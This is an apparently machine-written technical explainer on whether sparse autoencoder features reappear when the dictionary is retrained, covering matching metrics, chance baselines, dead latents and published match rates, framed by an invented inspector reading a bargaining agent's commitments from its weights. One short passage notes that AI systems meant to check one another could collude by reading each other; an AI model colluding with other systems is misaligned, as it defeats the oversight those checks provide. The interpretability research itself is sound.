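# Whether sparse autoencoder features stay the same when the dictionary is retrained, and what an inspector can conclude from them

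## What a sparse dictionary is and what an inspector wants from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal workings of a larger one. The larger network computes long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by reading them. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Many of the dictionary's entries correspond to something a person can name, such as mathematical text or a particular chemical element. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies neural networks through their internal computations.

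A dictionary is the product of a training run, so if somebody retrains the SAE from a different random starting point, many of the entries change even though the network under study is the same. Someone browsing a network for ideas can tolerate this, but it is a bigger problem for an inspector, meaning a person or system with access to a network's weights (the numbers set by training) who must say what an AI agent will do in a situation that has not come up yet. The inspector would like to point to one entry and say that the agent's decision depends on it. It is far from obvious whether anyone can say so, given how much a second dictionary may differ from the first.

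### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each activation has 768 numbers.

SAEs often work on the part of a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) that researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the activation at layer $\ell$ is

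$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's vector as it enters the network. The attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there. Each component reads the sum so far and adds its own output. Because the network builds the activation by addition, it is reasonable to try to split it back into a sum, but the equation doesn't guarantee that a person will be able to name the parts.

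The obvious parts to try are the neurons, the single entries of the vector. Early researchers hoped that each would stand for one thing, and a few nearly do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to French text. Switching such a neuron off raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so even a neuron with a clear meaning may contribute little to a larger model's performance. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things with no visible connection.

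The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the example of a network with a single neuron that must represent two independent properties, each present with a small probability $p$. It can set the neuron to $h = f_1 - f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. A positive value then means the first property and a negative value the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the neuron is zero. That happens with probability $p^2$, or once in ten thousand inputs if $p$ is 1%. If the network reserved the neuron for one property, it would miss the other once in a hundred inputs. Sharing the neuron therefore causes fewer errors when the properties are rare, but it makes the neuron react to two unrelated things.

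The method of reading also matters in this example. The ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, separates the two properties almost perfectly when they are rare. The best linear reading recovers at most half of the variation in either, however rare they are. Three properties fit into two dimensions in the same way, along directions 120 degrees apart, if only one is present at a time.

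Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two features lie along two neurons and both features are rotated by 45 degrees in that plane, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and do not overlap. No operation in the residual stream singles out the neuron axes, so features have no particular reason to lie along them. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, along with the assumption that features are directions. Dictionary methods use the assumption that features are directions as a working approximation, although some known representations are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces.

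### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, then finding the directions is an old problem from signal processing known as sparse coding. One looks for a dictionary $D$ and a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, such that $h \approx Dz$. Classical methods search for the best $z$ afresh for every $h$, which is too slow for the volume of activations that a language model produces. An SAE learns a quick formula for the coefficients instead. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder computes the coefficients from the activation $x$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

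$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The activation has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $m$, usually many more. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, where $n$ is 768, Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 directions. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Row $i$ of $W^{\text{enc}}$ determines when latent $i$ fires. The SAE multiplies this row by the activation, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, which returns zero unless the result is large enough. When latent $i$ fires, it contributes its direction, column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$, scaled by its value $f_i(x)$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these contributions plus a constant.

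Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE with so many latents could copy its input without revealing anything useful about it. The auxiliary term, which only some designs have, deals with latents that stop firing and therefore stop learning. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the latents in a very large dictionary can die this way, and that one recipe reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

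This loss measures only how accurately and sparsely a dictionary reconstructs the activation. It does not depend on what the features mean or what the network later does with the activation. Two different dictionaries whose reconstructions are equally accurate and sparse therefore have the same loss.

Ideally the penalty would be the number of latents that fire. But that number does not change when a latent's value changes slightly, so gradient descent, which works by small adjustments, cannot minimize it directly. The common designs differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

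- The ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty is the original recipe. It uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and penalizes the sum of the latents' values instead of their number.
- The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values on each activation, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.
- The BatchTopK SAE keeps the $Bk$ largest values across a batch of $B$ activations, so that a complicated activation can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the competition within the batch.
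- The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A value above the threshold passes unchanged, and anything else becomes zero.

The L1 penalty depends on the size of a latent's value as well as on whether it is nonzero, so the SAE learns to underestimate the strength of features. The other three designs avoid this. Under TopK, however, whether a latent fires depends on how strong all the others are. This matters to anyone interpreting an inactive latent, which may be at zero because its feature is absent or because $k$ other latents were larger.

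After the SAE is trained, a researcher (or another language model) looks at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a label for it. The label names a feature, which is a property of the input. It does not show that the latent corresponds to something the network itself uses as a unit, which is why Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent". Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, comes with a similar caution that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that the model has 30 million features.

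### The hope for canonical units

Many researchers hoped that a dictionary would be more than a useful description of a network. Early SAE researchers conjectured that a sufficiently large one would find the network's "true features", the units in which it computes. Leask and colleagues made this hope precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if there is no other such set, apart from the same directions reordered or rescaled. It is complete if it leaves out none of the network's features, and atomic if none of its units can be broken into smaller ones.

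An inspector would want a dictionary that is unique, complete and atomic. If it were unique, it would not matter who trained the SAE or which seed (the number that sets the random starting weights) they used. If it were also complete, it would list everything the decision depends on, so a thorough search that failed to find a property would be evidence that the decision does not depend on it. If its units were atomic, no latent would combine the property of interest with another that merely tended to accompany it in the training text.

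Leask and colleagues think that SAEs do not deliver such units. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. This is sensible advice for exploratory research, but it is harder to follow for an inspector who has to sign a statement about an agent. The agent will do the same thing whichever dictionary size the inspector chooses, so if the verdict changes with the size, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

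### Decisions that the weights already contain

A committed decision is a choice that an agent's weights already determine for a situation that has not yet arisen. A network with frozen weights assigns definite probabilities to its outputs for every possible input, so in this limited sense it has already made all its decisions. The commitment lasts only until someone retrains or replaces the network. If the agent picks its outputs at random, the weights determine how likely each output is, but not which one it picks.

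To be useful, a commitment must both bind the actor and be believed by others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong between AI systems, defines a commitment as a course of action that the actor cannot abandon, or can abandon only with significant loss. It is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. One example in the report is a seller who turns down a low but still profitable offer to get better ones later. This works only if buyers believe the seller is stubborn, and since any seller can claim to be, a sensible buyer will want evidence. Frozen weights bind an AI system to a decision but don't convince others that it will follow through, unless they can read the decision from the weights.

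The classic model of agents that read each other comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Two players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Say that each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. In the ordinary game both defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program as text before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then get 2. A player who submitted anything else would meet defection and get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that, in other games too,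 program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

The identical-file program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points to the simplest way to break it, which is to add a comment to one copy. The two copies then defect against each other, although they would behave alike in every other respect. Two neural networks from different developers will never be identical files, so comparing them number by number is no use, and one has to find out what the other program does. Later work in this line uses programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperate only if they find one.

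A model's weights are harder to read than a short program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play open-source games by writing programs for one another to read. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged, but the players' commitments were in readable code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) list model weights, software code and company bylaws as devices that can carry a commitment, but acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and a large language model. They expect mechanistic interpretability to help close that gap by identifying the parts of a model's computation that other agents could use to predict the model.

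Their experiments also bear on how good the reading has to be. Each program received only partial information about its opponent, and the transparency level was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. In one series, programs cooperated only if they put at least 80% probability on facing an opponent with whom they would cooperate. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When programs cooperated only if they were certain, cooperation required full transparency. These results come from a library of eight small programs, and the exact numbers will not carry over to other settings. But they suggest that an imperfect reading can be enough when the reader is willing to act without certainty.

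We may not want agents to be readable in this way. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation because it may be collusion when it occurs among AI systems that are supposed to check one another. A party that can make its promises credible can also make its threats credible.

### Four claims inside one sentence

In an invented example, a bargaining agent negotiates over how to divide 100 coins. The other side offers the agent a share, and if the agent refuses, both sides get nothing. The agent's developer has trained it to refuse any offer below 40%. Before the talks begin, the other side hires an inspector and gives it access to the agent's weights.

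The inspector trains a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ on the activations at the last token before the agent answers. One latent fires on low offers. Its value is 9 when the offer is 10%, 6 at 20%, 2 at 35%, and 0 from 40% upwards. The agent refused in every test negotiation in which the latent fired. This pattern suggests but does not establish that the latent controls the refusal, and that the other side should offer 40%.

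A good deal hangs on the report. If the agent would in fact take 20, believing in the commitment costs the other side 20 coins. If the commitment is real and the other side offers 20 anyway, the whole 100 is gone. And "this feature governs the decision" turns out to contain four separate claims:

1. The feature belongs to the network and not to one SAE run.
2. The feature covers every case of the decision.
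3. Changing the feature changes the decision.
4. The relation between feature and decision will hold in the situation to which the agent has committed itself.

Shi and colleagues draw related distinctions by ranking claims about a feature on six levels. From lowest to highest, the claims are that the activation contains some information about the feature, that the feature can be read out accurately, that its actual direction has been recovered, that the reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour, that the feature has a causal effect through the pathway the researcher named, and that an account of the feature correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to. They add that a claim at one level need not imply those below it. The inspector's four claims are just as loosely connected, so evidence for one may not support the others.

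The claim that the feature belongs to the network would be weaker if the inspector trained a second SAE from another seed and found no low-offer latent in it. The second SAE might instead have one latent for insulting proposals and another for numbers under forty, which together cover roughly the same offers. The agent could still be responding to low offers, because an offer's size can be perfectly readable from the activations even if no dictionary has identified the direction that the network uses. A latent that exists in only one dictionary but reliably tracks the refusals also seems useful for negotiations like the ones already tested, even if it isn't one of the network's own units. The case for relying on it is weaker when the inspector wants to make a commitment credible, since the agent's owner, or a sceptical third party, will train another SAE and expect to reach the same verdict.

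The inspector's tests all started from the latent, so they showed that the agent refuses when the latent fires. They did not test coverage, which is whether the latent fires whenever the agent refuses. For example, an offer phrased as "we keep seven tenths" is an offer of 30%, but the agent may refuse it without the latent firing. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about chatbots that refuse requests. Researchers found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but that does not make it the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

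Real dictionaries can lose some of the information about a model's decision. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how language models reason about culture, tried to predict from a model's internal state whether it would give what the study classed as a resisting response. Predictions were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature reached only 0.62 in a Llama model and 0.66 in a Gemma model. All active features together reached 0.72 and 0.79, still somewhat below the 0.78 and 0.83 from the full activation. A few features held most of the signal only in a third model, Qwen.

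In Qwen, the researchers also tested whether features control the model's answer, by intervening on them while the model wrote it. The features predicted the answer far better than they controlled it. In the bargaining example, the low-offer latent might be a by-product that tracks the low offer while another part of the network produces the refusal from other signals. Switching the latent off would then leave the refusal in place.

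Interventions do sometimes work. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports that pushing activations along SAE features changed how language-model agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is about as close to the invented bargainer as published experiments come. The features that changed the agents' play included those for "green" and "blue", the words that stood for cooperation and defection in the prompt, and more abstract ones such as "environment". Pushing along a direction can change behaviour that the direction does not ordinarily control, so it would be odd to conclude that a feature for "environment" governs the choice between cooperation and defection in normal play. The inspector therefore needs an intervention that resembles what happens in the network without interference.

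The last claim concerns the actual talks, which may look nothing like the tests. Suppose the inspector tested the agent on plain messages about 100 coins, but the real negotiation is about a company, with forty pages of terms and a midnight deadline. The agent may have learned its rule only for simple offers, in which case it won't keep its commitment. Or the inspector may fail to detect a commitment that the agent does keep. Even in the plain tests, the low-offer latent's value was only 2 at an offer of 35%. If the longer document activates 32 other latents with larger values, the TopK rule will set the low-offer latent to zero, and the inspector, seeing no activation, may tell the other side that 35% is safe to offer.

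## Training the dictionary again and matching its features

The inspector can check whether the low-offer feature belongs to the bargaining agent, and not just to one SAE run, by training the SAE again and looking for the same latent in the new dictionary. Researchers do this in slightly different ways, and some of the differences change the answer.

### What the two runs should share

The usual test trains the dictionary twice and changes only the seed. The network, layer, training text, dictionary size and sparsity level stay fixed, so any difference between the two dictionaries must come from the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) also fed every SAE its data in the same order.

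The order of the data is a second source of randomness, because an SAE learns from one batch of activations at a time and a different order can produce a different dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, looked at three studies of SAE stability. Two changed the starting weights and kept the order of the data. The third, which introduced archetypal SAEs, changed the order and started every run from the same dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also kept the order fixed. They warn that this probably makes the runs easier to match, though they did not test by how much.

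A sceptical third party who trains another SAE is unlikely to use the same sequence of batches, so the inspector's second run should change the data order as well as the seed. Most published match rates come from an easier test that changes only the seed.

### Why latents need matching

The inspector can't match latents between runs by their numbers. As Paulo and Belrose point out, shuffling the rows of an SAE's encoder and rearranging the columns of its decoder to fit makes the weights look completely different but leaves the function and features the same. The low-offer latent might be number 212 in one run and number 5,040 in the next.

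Researchers therefore pair latents by direction. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which for two directions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two decoder directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It does not depend on their lengths, which is useful because doubling a decoder direction in a ReLU SAE and halving the matching encoder row and bias leaves the SAE's output unchanged.

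A matching procedure can make mistakes, so it is worth testing on a case with a known answer. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched each SAE to a shuffled and rescaled copy of itself, and the procedure recovered the original feature order every time.

### Two ways to pair latents

The simpler method gives each latent in dictionary $A$ its nearest neighbour in dictionary $B$. If both have $m$ latents, the average over the whole dictionary is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

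$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Nearest-neighbour matching takes little compute and treats each latent separately, but several latents in $A$ can have the same nearest neighbour in $B$.

The alternative is one-to-one matching, in which every latent gets a different partner and the pairing as a whole makes the total cosine as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, though a dictionary of 65,536 latents still took only a few hours for Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They call the resulting average the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

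$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $\pi$ assigns each latent in $A$ its own latent in $B$. With more than two runs, one averages over all pairs of runs. The absolute value treats opposite directions as equivalent. That suits dictionaries whose coefficients can be negative, but SAE latents are usually zero or positive, and several other groups omit the absolute value.

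The two methods can disagree even in a tiny case. Suppose that each dictionary has three latents, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The largest values in the three rows are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, so the mean maximum cosine is 0.70. If a match requires a cosine above 0.7, the usual threshold, A1 and A2 both match B1. Under one-to-one matching, only one of them can be paired with B1, and the highest total comes from pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The cosines are then 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, so the mean is 0.65 and only A1 has a match.

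Suppose A2 is the inspector's low-offer latent and A1 fires on offers of any size. By maximum cosine, the low-offer latent reappears in the new run, but by one-to-one matching it doesn't. The one-to-one result seems more accurate, because B1 is much closer to A1 than to A2 and so is probably the new run's latent for offers in general.

On real dictionaries such conflicts are rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran both methods and found that 97.8% of the features matched by at least one method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the choice of method made almost no difference to the share of matched features. Where a latent had a nearer neighbour than its assigned partner, that neighbour was already assigned to another latent, as B1 is. Either method is therefore adequate for estimating an overall rate, but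 an inspector who cares about one particular latent should run both, since that latent may be an exception.

### Requiring the encoders to agree

Both methods, as described so far, use only decoder directions, not the encoder rows that determine when latents fire. Li made another copy of each SAE, keeping every decoder direction in place but moving the encoder rows to different latents. All the matched decoder cosines were exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed when Li removed matched latents and compared the effects on the network's output.

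Paulo and Belrose guard against this with a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and count two latents as a shared feature only if both runs pair them and both cosines exceed 0.7. In their dictionaries, these two conditions usually held or failed together. When the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed about a latent's partner, the cosines were mostly low.

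But this doesn't hold everywhere. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In one configuration, 48.28% of the latents had a decoder neighbour above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.74% satisfied the strict rule. The encoder requirement could explain this gap, or many latents could have had the same few decoder neighbours. Readers need to know the matching rule to interpret a claim like "48% of features matched".

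### From one rerun to a reappearance probability

A single rerun tells the inspector only whether the latent came back once. What the inspector would like to know is how often it comes back, which Gerasimov and colleagues call its reappearance probability. They train $N+1$ SAEs from different seeds, choose one as the anchor, and count the other runs in which a given anchor latent has a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

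The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a match for latent $i$ and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment used 96 SAEs, so a stable feature had a match in at least 91 of the other 95 runs, and an unstable one in at most 4.

Few inspectors will train 96 SAEs. Lim and colleagues mostly used three, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other two. This test is good enough for studying thousands of features at once, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. A feature that reappears in only 70% of reruns will pass it about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). To be 95% confident that a feature's reappearance probability is at least 0.95, an inspector would need 59 independent reruns, all with a match, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. This calculation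 also assumes that the inspector chose the feature before looking at the reruns.

PW-MCC needs far fewer runs. Song and colleagues found that two or three were enough for a steady estimate, since each comparison averages over thousands of latents. But an inspector can learn little about any one latent from that average. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a partner with a similarity of 0.80, or that four fifths have perfect partners and the rest have no match at all. Song and colleagues warn that a high average can hide instability among rare features, and a latent that fires only on low offers may well be rare.

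Comparing every pair of runs also provides less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Nine SAEs make 36 pairs, but each SAE is in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight results. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats the pairwise statistics as dependent. Error bars calculated as if the pairs were independent would probably be too narrow.

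### What unrelated dictionaries would score

A mean cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated dictionaries would get. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, as Jedryszek and Crook note. But a matching procedure doesn't compare a latent with one random direction. It picks the best of thousands, and the best of thousands will be a good deal higher. For $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected maximum is somewhat below

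$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

With 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions, this estimate of the chance level is 0.19, and the true figure is about 0.17. The chance level rises with the size of the dictionary and falls as the number of dimensions increases, so the same score can be further above chance in one network than in another.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived a more exact version from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its predictions came within 0.03% of measured baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. Liu reports scores as multiples of chance. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, TopK SAEs reached a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level, which implies a random level of about 0.30. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, measures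 chance more directly by scoring two random dictionaries of the same size and printing the result beside the real one.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstructions seemed to have stopped improving while decoder similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of chance. An inspector who judged such an SAE by its reconstruction error would think it was fully trained, even though a second run would learn almost entirely different features.

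Unlike random directions, those in a trained dictionary bunch together in some regions, so a latent in a crowded region might find a partner above 0.7 just because there are so many candidates. Lim and colleagues tested this by rotating one of the two dictionaries at random. The rotation keeps every angle within that dictionary, including the bunching, but destroys any correspondence with the other one. No pairing with a rotated dictionary exceeded 0.7, so chance contributed essentially nothing to the number of matches at that threshold in their setting.

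A random rotation can make the chance level look too low. Activations often have a large average component, and if the directions in both dictionaries lean towards it, unrelated latents will look alike. Rotating one dictionary removes that similarity. Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect of the average in cluster centres of activations, which some methods use as starting directions. The mean cosine between different centres was 0.362 in a language model and 0.298 in a vision model, and subtracting the average activation first brought both to roughly zero. Centring the activations before training is safer. The inspector can also keep both dictionaries as they are and swap partners among the matched pairs, which preserves the similarity caused by the average.

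### How the count can mislead

Dead latents, which have stopped firing, are the most common problem in matching. Their directions mean little and seldom have a match, so they lower the match rate. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with $k = 256$, 69.3% of the latents were dead. Only 3.4% of all latents were stable, compared with about 16% of those that fired at least 100 times on the test text. An inspector whose latent clearly fires should use the figure for live latents.

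"Live" has no agreed meaning. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder direction exceeds 0.1, which doesn't directly measure how often it fires. Brzozowski and Chung mention differences in the number of dead latents as a possible reason studies disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more or less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

Attempts to revive dead latents can instead inflate the measured similarity between runs. When Liu reset dead latents during training, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, which would have looked like excellent agreement if training had stopped there, but it later fell below that of SAEs trained without the resets.

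Duplicates can also inflate a score. If a dictionary contains five near-copies of one direction, all five can match a single latent in the other dictionary under maximum cosine. One-to-one matching prevents this, unless the other dictionary has copies too. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated alongside its consistency scores. Lim and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in their own dictionaries and found almost none, so duplicates may be a problem only for some training methods.

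The 0.7 threshold is a convention that Gerasimov and colleagues adopted from Leask and colleagues. It is more permissive than it sounds, because two directions can be nearly 46 degrees apart and still match. For example, a direction halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would match both, even though their cosine with each other is zero.

Real matches look much better than this worst case. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. For $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidate. Song and colleagues had a language model explain each latent and rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.336 and 0.580 averaged 4.12, and pairs above 0.580 averaged 8.28. Paulo and Belrose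 also found that pairs fall into two fairly distinct groups, one with high cosines and one with low, so a moderate change of threshold reclassifies relatively few pairs.

The exact percentages depend on the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising it lowered the stable share and increased the unstable share for every type of SAE they tried, although the ranking of the types stayed the same. If the low-offer latent's best match has a cosine of 0.71, the inspector should report that number and not just say that the latent matched.

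Finally, two SAEs may not be independent. If they have the same shape and seed, latents with the same index start out pointing the same way, and some of that resemblance can survive training. This seems to have happened with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, with encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the positive results probably depended on this.

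Brzozowski and Chung recommend measuring the distance between two runs throughout training, not only at the end. If the runs are converging, the distance starts high and falls. With ordinary TopK SAEs on a small language model, the mean cosine distance to the nearest neighbour (1 minus the cosine) fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. If the distance is already low at the first step, the runs began alike, and their agreement at the end is not evidence that the data led them to the same features. An inspector who downloads two finished SAEs usually can't make this check, and with Gemma Scope would have to train at least one more SAE from a new seed.

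## How many features come back

When researchers retrain an SAE and change only the seed, the share of latents that have a match ranges from less than 5% to more than 90%. The result depends on the network, the type of SAE, the size of the dictionary, the number of latents that may fire at once and the length of training. Published figures therefore give an inspector only a rough idea of what to expect, and the inspector should look for a study whose SAEs resemble their own.

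### From 30% to 75%

Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, an open language model. The first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which requires both the encoder and decoder to match. In Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

Even with all nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So the latents must differ a lot, with some coming back almost every time and others almost never. Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one SAE. The best fit levels off above zero, which would mean that some latents would have no counterpart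 however many SAEs one trained, though nine runs are not much to extrapolate from.

The 96 TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 show the same split. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. Many features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Elsewhere, the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

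The mean reappearance probability is also the expected share of latents that match between two runs, so the 75% is comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Part of the gap is probably because Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream, not on the output of an MLP. On Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents at layer 7, they found that 57% were stable, which puts the average match rate at 54% or higher. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in the small models GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

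The hypothetical inspector used a TopK SAE with $k = 32$. The closest published case is GPT-2 at the same $k$, where 62% of the features were stable and 5% were unstable. These are reasonable starting odds for a randomly picked latent, but they may not apply to the low-offer latent because the inspector did not pick it at random.

### What the unstable features are like

Some of the latents that fail to come back have clear meanings, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that the next run will contain the same latent. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent and then tested how well the explanation predicted where the latent fires. Latents found in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, where guessing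 would give 0.5, but the cosine with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such latents are.

In GPT-2, unstable features mostly respond to spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar expressions. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100. The low-offer latent responds to what an offer means, so by this standard it looks more like a stable feature.

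Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable features matter. They removed $N$ random stable features from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, $4N$ random unstable ones. They removed more unstable features to compensate for how rarely these fire, on average on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones. They then measured how much of the activations' variation the reconstruction still captured, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when it continued from that reconstruction. Removing even a large number of unstable features did little harm by either measure, while removing far fewer stable features did much more.

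This is a good reason to concentrate on stable features when describing the network as a whole, but not a good reason for an inspector to dismiss an unstable latent. The tests average over ordinary web text, where low offers in a bargaining game hardly ever occur. Even if the agent's refusal depended entirely on the low-offer latent, removing that latent would barely change the average.

### Larger dictionaries and larger k

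Paulo and Belrose found that, all else equal, larger dictionaries have a smaller share of latents in common. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a study of GPT-2 Small posted on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern. In SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the match rate between two seeds fell from 83% with 3,072 latents to 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288. The author had expected the reverse, on the theory that one ideal set of features exists and a larger dictionary would capture more of it.

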